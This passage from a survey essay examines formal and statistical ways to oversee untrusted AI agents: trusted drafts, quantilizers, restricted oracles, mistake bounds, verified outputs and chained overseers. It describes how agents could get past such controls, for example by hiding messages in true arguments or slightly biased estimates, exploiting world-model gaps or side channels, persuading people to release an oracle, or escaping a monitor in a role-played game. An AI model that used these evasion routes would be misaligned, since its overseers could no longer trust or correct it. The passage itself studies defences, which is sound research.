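These proofs work only for computations that tolerate some wrong human judgments. Using cryptography wouldn't remove this restriction, because cryptographic proof systems have the same limitation. Off-the-shelf ones can't handle human judgments at all, even in computations that tolerate some errors.

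Without cryptography, the overseer must either do more work, as in Chen and colleagues' statistical protocols, or control the machine that runs the agent so that the overseer can rewind the agent. Guan and colleagues do not count the work of saving and restoring the agent's state, although a real model would have to copy its state each time.

Rewinding also convinces only the party that does it. A regulator could check a one-message cryptographic proof without access to the company's computers. To rely on a rewindable proof, the regulator would have to control the machine or trust someone who does.

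## Can limits on outputs or on the cost of errors replace limits on capability?

An overseer that can't rely on cryptography or rewind the agent can still restrict what the agent can choose. It can make the agent pick from outputs that a trusted source wrote, limit its answers to a few bits, or give it only tasks where no single mistake matters much. The resulting bounds hold however intelligent the agent is, because they depend only on how many options the agent has or how many errors the overseer can make. But these restrictions make the agent less useful, and someone has to know how dangerous the options are.

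### Picking from trusted drafts

Suppose a trusted model drafts 100 replies to a customer, an untrusted agent picks one, and a program sends exactly that draft. Each draft has probability *p* of being disastrous. The agent can send a disastrous draft only if there is one among the *k* on offer, and the chance of that is at most

*p* + *p* + … + *p* = *kp*.

With *k* = 100 and *p* = one in a million, the risk is at most one in 10,000, however the agent chooses. The drafts don't have to be independent, but the agent must not be able to influence them, edit them or ask for more.

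The agent's usefulness is limited for the same reason. If one draft in 1,000 is excellent, a set of 100 contains an excellent one only about 9.5% of the time. With 1,000 drafts this rises to 63%, but the bound on the chance of disaster also rises, to one in 1,000. The method is worth using when good outputs are rare but far more common than disastrous ones. It can't produce an output that the source would never produce.

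The risk also grows with use. If an agent sends a disastrous draft whenever it sees one, the chance that it has sent at least one after 10,000 choices from 100 drafts each is 63%, compared with 1% for the source alone.

The bound is only as reliable as the estimate of *p*. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a million, the overseer would have to inspect about three million drafts from the situations in which the agent will work and find no disasters. This is a serious difficulty, but testing a trusted source is still more informative than testing the agent, because the source won't behave well during tests in order to do damage later.

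### Quantilizers

Taylor (2016) built a similar limit into how an agent makes decisions. The design, called a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. A *q*-quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q* (summarized in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper*, 2015).

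Picking from the top tenth makes each of those actions ten times as likely as before and rules out the rest. So if *γ*(*a*) is the base probability of action *a*, and *c*(*a*) ≥ 0 is a cost that the utility function leaves out, the expected cost is at most

Σ (*γ*(*a*)/*q*) *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × the expected cost of the base distribution.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. If there are 1,000 apples and the rotten one looks best, an agent that always takes the best-looking apple picks the rotten one every time, while a 0.1-quantilizer picks it 1% of the time.

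The bound holds for any ranking, even one chosen maliciously, so an untrusted agent could rank the actions and the overseer could then make the random draw.

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on its base distribution. Carey's *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, requires the distribution's average hidden cost to be small, on the reasoning that people may leave some possible failures out of the utility function but should remember to include mistakes they often make themselves. The hidden effects must also be harmful or neutral, never beneficial. Suppose half of the base actions do 1,000 units of hidden harm and the other half do 1,000 units of hidden good. The average is zero, but a quantilizer may select only the harmful half. Carey shows that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of the base distribution keeps a guarantee.

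Under the original assumption that hidden effects are never beneficial, no other method gets more utility for the same bound on cost. A method that always settles on one action can fail completely, because that action may carry all the hidden cost. The loss of performance may still be too high. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects this kind of limited optimisation as unlikely to be cost-effective, since it restricts all of the agent's planning, not just the dangerous part.

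More basically, MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster needs ten particular actions in a row, and a person would take each of them 10% of the time. The person would complete the sequence by chance once in ten billion attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks the next action in the sequence highest at every step completes it every time. The designer could quantilize over whole ten-step plans instead, which limits the increase in the disaster's probability to a factor of 10, but then the agent selects only once instead of ten times. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* offers an efficient algorithm for repeated decisions, but it assumes that the costs of different decisions are independent, which is false for the ten-step disaster.

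### Short answers

An answer of *n* bits can take at most 2^*n* values. If the answer is the agent's only influence on the world, the agent can choose among at most 2^*n* futures. A yes-or-no answer gives it two, and a ten-bit answer gives it 1,024.

Limiting an answer to *n* bits also limits its risk compared with a random answer. The most dangerous answer can't be more than 2^*n* times as dangerous as the average one, so an agent's "yes" or "no" is at most twice as risky as a coin toss. But neither bound limits how bad a single outcome can be. If "yes" means opening a dam, one bit is enough to flood a valley, and a coin toss would already have a 50% chance of causing the flood.

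Limiting an AI to short answers helps mainly because people can check every possible answer in advance. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use "oracle" to mean an AI system that can act only by answering questions, not a black box as in earlier sections. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one thing it could write would persuade or trick people into releasing it. In their low-bandwidth design, the oracle must choose from a list of answers that people have already judged safe. To check a ten-bit list, people must consider 1,024 answers and what readers would do after seeing each one. A hundred words of free text carry very roughly 600 bits, which allows about 10^180 answers.

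Answers that are safe individually can be dangerous together. If people trust any five-bit message, they might ask two oracles for five bits each, but the two answers together make a ten-bit message that nobody has checked. Armstrong and O'Rourke would verify and reward the first answer, then shut down that oracle before asking the second. They also require each oracle to care only about the reward for its next answer. An overseer that makes no assumption about motives has to count every bit the agent ever sends, so 100 yes-or-no answers count as 100 bits.

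Restricting answers to short lists excludes most open-ended work, but it allows more than one might expect. For example, people could ask the oracle which of 1,000 research projects to fund, fund both its choice and a randomly selected project, and reward it according to how much better its choice did. Questions are unsuitable when the answer can make itself true. If the oracle names a share that will rise, investors may buy it for that reason, and the oracle will then have caused the rise instead of predicting it.

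### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the counterfactual oracle, allows long answers and relies on the oracle's incentives instead. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with zero reward before people read the answer.

Suppose an oracle predicts a quantity *F* with an answer *o*, and the machine hides the answer if an event *E* happens. The oracle could be rewarded only if *E* happens, with a reward of −(*F* − *o*)² plus a constant large enough that a good prediction earns more than zero. Its best answer is the expected value of *F* given *E*. Since nobody reads the answer when *E* happens, the oracle can't raise its reward by influencing its readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes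 the same point with a diagram in which no path leads from the actual world to the reward.

The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company heading for a profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 if the published forecast was 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. The overseer also has to leave some answers unread, and can ask only questions whose answers a machine can later score. For example, if the question is whether a medical treatment works, people must test the treatment when the answer is hidden. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids hiding real answers by building the hidden-answer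 case into the model that the system plans with.

This is an equilibrium guarantee, so it covers an oracle of any intelligence, but only if the oracle's goal is the reward. It also fails if the oracle can manipulate the machine that marks its answers, or if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first could then be predicting a world shaped by the second's answer. The low-bandwidth list doesn't depend on the oracle's goals, at least for a single answer, so designers could fall back on it when they are unsure what those goals are.

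### Counting the overseer's mistakes

Other bounds let the agent propose anything but limit how often it can fool an overseer that learns. Suppose an agent proposes money transfers, and a transfer is harmful if it exceeds a threshold the overseer doesn't know. The threshold is a whole number of cents up to $10,000, so there are a million possible values. After each decision, the overseer finds out whether the transfer was harmful.

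The halving algorithm approves a transfer if most of the remaining candidates would allow it, and then discards every candidate that gave the wrong verdict. *Online Learning*, a set of lecture notes, gives the short proof that it makes few mistakes. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates are wrong too. After *M* mistakes, at most *N*/2^*M* of the original *N* remain. The true limit always remains, so 1 ≤ *N*/2^*M*, and therefore

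*M* ≤ log₂ *N*.

With a million candidate rules, the overseer makes at most 19 mistakes, even if the agent knows the algorithm and picks every transfer to fool it. Doubling the number of rules raises this limit by only one, so the overseer can consider a great many rules if it has the computing power to consult them all.

All 19 mistakes could be approvals of harmful transfers. The overseer can avoid these by being stricter, at the cost of many more false alarms or questions:

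| How the overseer decides | Harmful transfers approved, at most | Harmless transfers blocked, at most | Questions to a person, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority of candidates | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| Approve only if all candidates agree | 0 | 999,999 | 0 |
| Ask a person whenever candidates disagree | 0 | 0 | 999,999 |
| First ask a person about amounts halfway between the remaining candidates | 0 | 0 | 20 |

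The first row allows 19 mistakes in total, of either kind. The large numbers arise because an uncooperative agent can raise its request one cent at a time, so that each verdict eliminates only one candidate. In the last row the overseer chooses the amounts, which works if the person can judge transfers that nobody has proposed.

The proof assumes that one candidate is always right. If the best candidate makes *m* mistakes, the overseer can restore the full set each time it has discarded every candidate. Lecture slides from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago give a bound of (*m* + 1) log₂ *N* on the total number of mistakes with this method, where *N* is the number of candidates. If the best of a million rules is wrong 10,000 times in a million decisions, the bound is about 200,000 mistakes.

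The Hedge algorithm does much better by reducing a rule's weight when it errs instead of discarding it. For each decision, the overseer picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows it. The number of extra mistakes compared with the best rule in hindsight is called the regret. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, proves that over *T* decisions the expected regret is at most

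√(2*T* ln *N*).

In the example, that is about 5,300 mistakes on top of the best rule's 10,000. Regret per decision shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case.

### When no single mistake matters

These bounds limit the number of mistakes but not their severity. The agent chooses when the 19 mistakes happen, and if one of them can bankrupt the company, the limit doesn't prevent that.

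Christiano therefore separates out the case in which such bounds are enough. In *Low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average over a long period matters. Let *ρ* be the most that one decision can cost, and *k* the number of decisions that pass before the system has learned from a given one. The goal is to lose no more than about

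*ρk*√*T*

over *T* decisions, compared with a system that always does what people want. If a decision can cost at most $1, and learning from it takes 100 decisions, the loss over a million decisions is about $100,000, or ten cents each (ignoring constants). If one decision can cost $1 billion, the same formula gives a loss of $100 trillion, which is no guarantee at all.

When the stakes are low, developers don't have to foresee every situation. The system may behave badly when conditions change, but developers can keep retraining it on the new cases, and the total harm done while it adapts stays small. Buhl and colleagues rely on similar reasoning when they continue to train debaters during deployment. The square-root bound has been proved only for a class of simple learning problems that excludes neural networks. Christiano expects something like the bound to hold for neural networks anyway,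 and says the experiments he knows of are consistent with this.

Assuming low stakes may amount to assuming limited capability. Christiano's definition of low stakes requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources, and a sufficiently capable agent might do either with a few decisions. He treats the low-stakes case as a subproblem worth solving first, without claiming that the real world is low-stakes, and leaves catastrophes for separate work. Overseers can also lower the stakes themselves, for instance by capping each transfer or delaying large changes, and an execution monitor can enforce such caps on an agent of any capability.

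Even then, somebody has to recognise the mistakes. Christiano warns that if people can't understand what the system is doing, things can get worse in many small steps, none of which looks alarming.

### Asking for help

Most learning algorithms find out what is harmful by trying it, which is unacceptable if an error can't be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell which is which. No learner can guarantee a good result here by itself, but it could ask someone who knows.

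In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out when asking for help is enough. At each step, the learner either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Its score is the probability of getting through all *T* steps without a catastrophe, and its regret is the mentor's score minus its own. They first show that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, then in the worst case a learner that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. They prove this by dividing the possible situations into many small regions and setting the safe action in each one independently, so the learner can't use advice about one region to choose safely in another.

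The positive result needs two assumptions. First, the mentor must follow a rule from a class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are harmless. Second, advice must carry over to similar situations, an assumption called local generalization. Using the mentor's advice for situation *x*′ in situation *x*, instead of the advice for *x*, must change the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step by at most *L* times the distance between *x* and *x*′, for some constant *L*.

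The algorithm runs a version of Hedge, but asks for help whenever the nearest situation in which the mentor recommended the same action is more than a distance *ε* away. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and asking limits the harm that each one can do. The total added risk is therefore at most about

*L* × *ε* × (number of mistakes).

With *L* = 1, *ε* = 0.0001 and 100 mistakes, that is 1%. If the learner uses a smaller *ε* for longer periods, its added risk and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor can both approach zero. The later paper extends this result to reward, so the learner also does nearly as much useful work as the mentor when some actions are irreversible.

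The learner may have to ask very often, though. The number of questions needed to cover all the kinds of situation grows exponentially with the number of features, *n*, that describe a situation. In the later paper, the bound for *T* steps is proportional to *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one feature and about 530,000 with ten, which is more than one question for every two steps. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that giving the learner a set of examples at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions. The guarantee also compares the learner only with its mentor, so it doesn't ensure that the learner will do better than a person could.

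An untrusted agent can't be relied on to ask for help, so the overseer would have to run the algorithm instead, treating the agent's proposals as the situations and a human reviewer as the mentor. Because an adversary then picks the situations, the theorem requires a stricter kind of learnability, with a limit on how many mistakes an adversary can force. The transfer rule meets this condition if amounts are in whole cents, but not if they can be any real number, because there is always another amount between any two the overseer has already seen.

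The overseer also needs a reliable way to tell whether a proposal resembles earlier ones. The theorems assume it can measure this perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to detecting unfamiliar inputs without error, a major open problem. A more capable agent would be better at finding a harmful proposal that looks familiar, so the guarantee still depends on the agent's capability unless the similarity measure can withstand a deliberate search for its flaws.

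## What do the proofs leave out?

A theorem about oversight describes a simplified world in which people's judgments are correct by definition, the rules match what their authors meant, and computers do exactly what their programs specify. An agent of unlimited capability can't invalidate a correct proof, but it can search for ways the real world differs from the simplified one.

### A judge who makes mistakes

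Most protocols that let a weak verifier consult people model human judgment as an oracle. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that these protocols treat a person's judgments as defining what is correct. The theorem then guarantees only the output that human judgment would lead to, even where that judgment is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues make the human the verifier instead and allow for errors. Suppose an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser draws one requirement at random from a complete list, such as that a certain speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and compares it with the records. Two numbers describe each check:

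- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly.
- *c* is the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly.

A false claim therefore passes a check with probability at most *r* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The review starts with a score of 1, and each passed check divides the score by *r*. A failed check sets the score to zero and ends the review. The organiser accepts the claim once the score reaches 20. If the claim is false, the score can't rise on average, because it grows by a factor of 1/*r* with probability at most *r* and otherwise drops to zero. Since the score starts at 1, its chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the organiser accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time, however the AI system adapts its answers.

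Human error makes it harder for true claims to be accepted. The table takes *q* = 1/2 and assumes that an honest AI system always supplies the evidence needed.

| Person does each check correctly, at least | Passes needed | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 5 | 100% of the time |
| 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 70% | 7 | 8% |

The problem is much worse with a long schedule. If there are 100 requirements, a random check may miss a single conflict 99% of the time, and an organiser who does 90% of checks correctly needs more than 300 passes.

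The theorem puts no limit on the AI system's capability, but *c* may depend on that capability. The bound has to hold after every possible answer, including accurate answers presented in a way that makes the check hard. An average success rate across people and tasks doesn't establish this. Zhang and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether people can do such checks reliably. They cite a fact-checking experiment in which explanations from language models made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

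Their own simulations used language models on both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to 198 science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of them. Haiku accepted 9% when Sonnet was told that the verifier was smaller and instructed to keep its defence convincing, though the difference may be chance. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where Sonnet wasn't trying to deceive, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. These simulations suggest that a verifier can become useless when the questions are too hard for it, but they don't measure *c* for people.

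### True statements that carry messages

An agent can also influence a judge who reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater proves that it is with true evidence, but picks evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge comes to believe this about the maintenance, although nobody examined the claim. If any one of four defects would prove the bridge unsafe, the debater's choice of which to mention can convey two bits of information.

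The paper's main theorem concerns debates about computations that involve chance. At each step, the debater states the probability that the next bit of the record is 1, and an opponent can challenge it. These probabilities are estimates, so the judge must tolerate small errors. A debater can exploit this by shifting every estimate slightly up to signal "yes" to some hidden question, or slightly down to signal "no".

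For the least sensitive computations the theorem covers, the judge rejects a probability estimate only if it seems wrong by at least 1/600. Shifts below 1/2,400 change the debater's chance of winning by less than 1.5 percentage points. Suppose 25 million steps are fair coin tosses and the debater shifts each probability by 0.0004 in the same direction. The expected number of 1s changes by 10,000, while the actual count typically varies by chance by only about 2,500, so the debater can send a signal to anyone who counts the 1s.

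In general, with a shift of Δ and *T* rounds, the information disclosed is at least proportional to

Δ²*T*

until the hidden answer is fully revealed. For a fixed shift, this grows linearly with the number of rounds. The theorem measures what the record contains, not whether the judge notices or believes it. It also assumes that the judge sees the whole record when nobody raises a challenge, and a judge who reads only a few steps would probably learn much less. The result proves that correct verdicts don't rule out hidden messages, but it isn't evidence that debaters can persuade people this way.

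A partial remedy is to let the opponent also object when the estimates lean in one direction on average over a window of recent rounds. Random errors mostly cancel out but a steady shift doesn't, so a window of 10,000 rounds can expose shifts 100 times smaller than a single round can. A debater whose shift is large enough for the window to expose wins at most 1 in 150 debates, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 3/5 of the time. Checking the longer window takes the judge more work. The remedy stops only steady shifts and doesn't address the choice between equally true arguments.

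### Proving that an output is safe

Overseers could rely less on human judges by having software check a mathematical proof that an output is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such approaches, which they call guaranteed safe AI. Each has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
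- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system or its output meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper bound on the chance that it doesn't.

For instance, an agent might propose settings for a power grid. The world model describes how the grid responds, the specification requires that no line exceed its capacity, and the verifier accepts only settings that come with a proof that they meet the specification under that model.

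The agent can write the proof itself, as with proof-carrying code, because a sound checker rejects invalid proofs no matter who wrote them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code.

But the checker can't determine whether the proved statement is the one that matters. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI systems produce more of the proofs. People will have to audit these most carefully.

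Mistakes in the specification become more dangerous as the agent becomes more capable. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable stand-in for harm may track real harm in ordinary situations but stop tracking it when a system optimises against the stand-in. A specification adequate for a weak planner may therefore fail with a stronger one.

Errors in the world model raise a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. With *ε* = 1/10,000 and 10,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%. The formula also requires the error rate to stay within *ε* for the actions the agent chooses. An agent that looked for the model's mistakes could run into them far more often than testers did when estimating *ε*.

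Verified outputs can carry hidden messages too, if the agent can choose among many that would pass verification. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The agent can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This is a much stronger remedy than looking for a steady shift, but it excludes most open-ended work, where many answers are acceptable. Designers could relax the requirement by limiting the agent's choice of answers rather than eliminating it.

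### Can anyone model a body or a society?

The harms that worry people most involve human bodies and societies, which are much harder to model than a power grid. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong proofs about such harms are out of reach for now. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

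Dickson's main biological example is a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. Dickson thinks that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

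Ammann replies that the model can be a sound overapproximation rather than an exact description. Such a model includes everything that could happen, but may also include much that couldn't. For example, the claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be reliable even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Ammann suggests that, to rule out infection, it would be enough to show that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. The machine would reject any sequence without such a proof, including some useful gene therapies.

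This is the same trade-off execution monitors make when they enforce a stricter rule than their designers want. It makes the problem much smaller, though Ammann accepts that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. It also covers only infection, and Dickson notes that a sequence could cause harm in other ways.

One reader objected that Dickson was attacking a stronger proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues had made. They had suggested narrower guarantees, such as DNA machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. A fixed list of pathogens is far easier to specify, but it doesn't protect against unlisted ones, and a very capable agent might be able to design one.

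Social harms are even harder to rule out by proof. As Dickson points out, a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context, and the developer of a chatbot can't know who will read its replies. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours and proving that the system is safe for every one of them. But if the set includes everything a clever agent could talk someone into, hardly any message could be proved safe. If it leaves some of those behaviours out, the proof doesn't cover an agent that persuades people into them. A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and I know of no answer in this literature.

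Ammann concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for areas such as power grids and supply chains.

Another commenter called the approach "vaporware" and argued that monitoring a deployed system would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. The charge of vaporware was fair when plans were the only evidence, but monitoring is still useful because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate. A monitor can detect a mismatch between the model and reality and hand control to a simpler backup system. This helps only if the mismatch is detected while the backup can still recover.

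Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down so others can challenge them, but the assumptions could still be false.

The British programme has become less ambitious about controlling AI. Its funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme's applications start with cybersecurity. Software is a sensible place to start because the code to be modelled is already a formal object. As AI systems get better at producing computer-checked proofs, the hard part is increasingly choosing what to prove.

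### The machine that runs the proof checker

Trusting a proof of the right statement still requires trusting the proof checker and the computer that runs it. Ammann's plan describes a database in which every stored theorem is true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". A bug in the checker rarely matters when authors are honest, because they would have to hit it by accident. A hostile author needs only one contradiction that the checker accepts, because any statement, including "this output is safe", follows from a contradiction. Inconsistent axioms would have the same effect.

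A small checker is easier for people to inspect. Overseers can also require several independently written checkers to accept each proof, although Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separate programmers sometimes make the same mistakes.

The software that connects the proof to the real system can also fail, as it did in early versions of Tether, the monitor with machine-checked rules.

Proofs about software usually assume that the hardware works as specified. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The theorems were still true, but the hardware didn't behave as they assumed. Verification can still make systems much harder to attack. Ammann cites a US defence programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Those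 tests are strong evidence that the components could resist the attackers of the time, but not that they could resist an AI agent no matter how capable it is.

The proofs can also leave out side channels, which are physical effects of a computation, such as its running time or power use, that can unintentionally reveal information. A proof that an agent sends only approved messages covers only the channels in its formal model, so a side channel outside that model can break the guarantee. The guarantee for rewindable proofs has a similar weakness because it requires that the agent keep no memory outside the saved state.

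Designers can extend the proofs down to the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a proposal to build larger systems from simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. The guarantee would then depend on whether the physical model is accurate and whether the manufacturer built what the proof describes.

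Dickson asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, with no defects or hidden changes. Someone who uses an AI system over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Ammann answers that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system, if people can also trust the hardware. But this again assumes a limit on the agent's computing power, because an agent without one could forge ordinary digital signatures. Physical inspection doesn't need that assumption, but Dickson thinks it would have to be intensive and continuous, and doubts that the leading AI companies would agree to it.

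## Which alignment schemes assume a bounded agent?

Worst-case proofs limit what the agent can reach and leave its intelligence unlimited. Most of the methods that AI developers use or propose work the other way round, because they are safe only while the agent lacks some ability. These bounds are of three kinds:

- Under an **absolute bound**, the agent can't do some particular thing, such as solve a hard problem without writing out the steps.
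- Under a **relative bound**, the agent is not much stronger than whoever checks it.
- Under a **detection bound**, the agent can't tell a test from real use.

The three kinds of bound fail for different reasons. An absolute bound fails once the agent's capability passes a fixed level, even if the checkers have improved. A relative bound can hold as long as the checkers keep pace with the agent. A detection bound can fail even for a fairly weak agent if the test is unrealistic.

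Some proposals also depend on things outside the agent. Debate needs an able and truthful opponent, quantilizers need a trustworthy base distribution, and guaranteed safe AI needs an accurate world model.

### Checkers that have to keep up

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard way to train chatbots. People rate a chatbot's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict the ratings, then adjust the chatbot to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. As Dung and Mai point out, this assumes that the raters recognise good work. If the chatbot makes a claim that they can't assess, they can judge only whether it sounds right.

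Training can also turn rare rating mistakes into common ones. Suppose 1% of a model's possible answers are false but so convincing that raters prefer them to any true answer. If training has the same effect as picking the best-rated of 300 random answers, the chosen answer will be false about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300). Developers who use the method often don't state this relative bound, but critics of the method have.

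Developers can replace the human raters with an AI model that follows written principles. This makes ratings cheaper and extends them to harder tasks, but the rating model then has to stay close in capability to the model it trains. Dung and Mai know of no demonstration that the method works when the rater is substantially weaker. A large jump in capability from one generation to the next could therefore leave developers without an adequate rater.

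**Amplification** tries to limit a model's capability through the way it is trained. A person splits a hard task into easier ones, gives these to weaker AI systems and combines the answers. Developers train a new model to imitate the whole team, and that model then helps with harder tasks. If everything the model can do comes from this process, it can't become more capable than its supervisors. Dung and Mai therefore don't count sudden capability gains among the method's weaknesses, though they expect it to reach a limit when tasks become too complex for a person to split.

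Today's leading models learn most of their abilities from large amounts of text before alignment training starts. Such a model may already be more capable than the team meant to supervise it, in which case the argument for amplification no longer applies. Dung and Mai know of no leading system trained with amplification.

**Recursive reward modelling** gives human raters AI assistants. To judge a long report, for example, a person might have one assistant check the sources and another check the calculations. Developers train each assistant on ratings of its own, simpler task. The method explicitly assumes that judging work is easier than doing it. It fails if the agent can fool the raters despite the assistants' help, or if an assistant learns to mislead the person it helps.

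Another approach is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which developers train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels, hoping it will learn the intended task without copying the mistakes. Dung and Mai report that experiments have found this effect on some tasks but not all. They expect the approach to fail if capabilities advance in large jumps.

### How oversight weakens as the gap widens

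In stacked oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The hope is that people can supervise a very strong agent through a chain of small steps. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how often this would work, based on language models playing four games in which one side acts as the overseer and the other tries to defeat it.

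They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If an overseer has rating *G* and an agent has rating *H*, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points below the opponent wins about 9% of the time. Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, and a separate rating for each role in each game. From the trends, Engels and colleagues estimated the success rate against an agent whose general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's, using whatever number of steps works best.

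| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players must identify a hidden opponent among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must keep an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for wider gaps. A judge who guesses at random in Debate is right half the time, so 51.7% is hardly better than no oversight.

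In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability improved the overseer's play more than the agent's. In Backdoor Code, it helped the agent more, mainly because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked. Overseers were no worse at noticing working backdoors when stronger models wrote them.

Stacking overseers improves the odds, but only up to a point. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an agent of the same general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to either role. If the agent's general rating is 800 points higher, a single overseer is 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. If four steps each cover 200 points of that gap, each overseer is 200 points ahead of the agent it oversees and succeeds 76% of the time. All four have to succeed, so the chain works 0.76^4, or about 33%, of the time. A fifth step would lower this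 slightly, because the extra chance of failure outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps. For an agent 1,600 points ahead, the best chain has eight steps and works only 11% of the time.

The exact percentages may be a poor guide to current systems. Engels and colleagues used models such as GPT-4o, much weaker than today's, and told them to act as adversaries instead of training them to. They also extended the trends in straight lines and assumed that the steps in a chain succeed or fail independently. A flaw shared by several models in the chain would violate that assumption.

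Engels and colleagues first tried their method on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who starts can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21, whatever the opponent does. Models with higher general ratings played better until they found this strategy, after which a higher rating gave no advantage. A protocol that is safe against an unbounded adversary puts the overseer in the first player's position. The estimates for the four oversight games assume that extra ability keeps helping.

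### Written reasoning and internal activity

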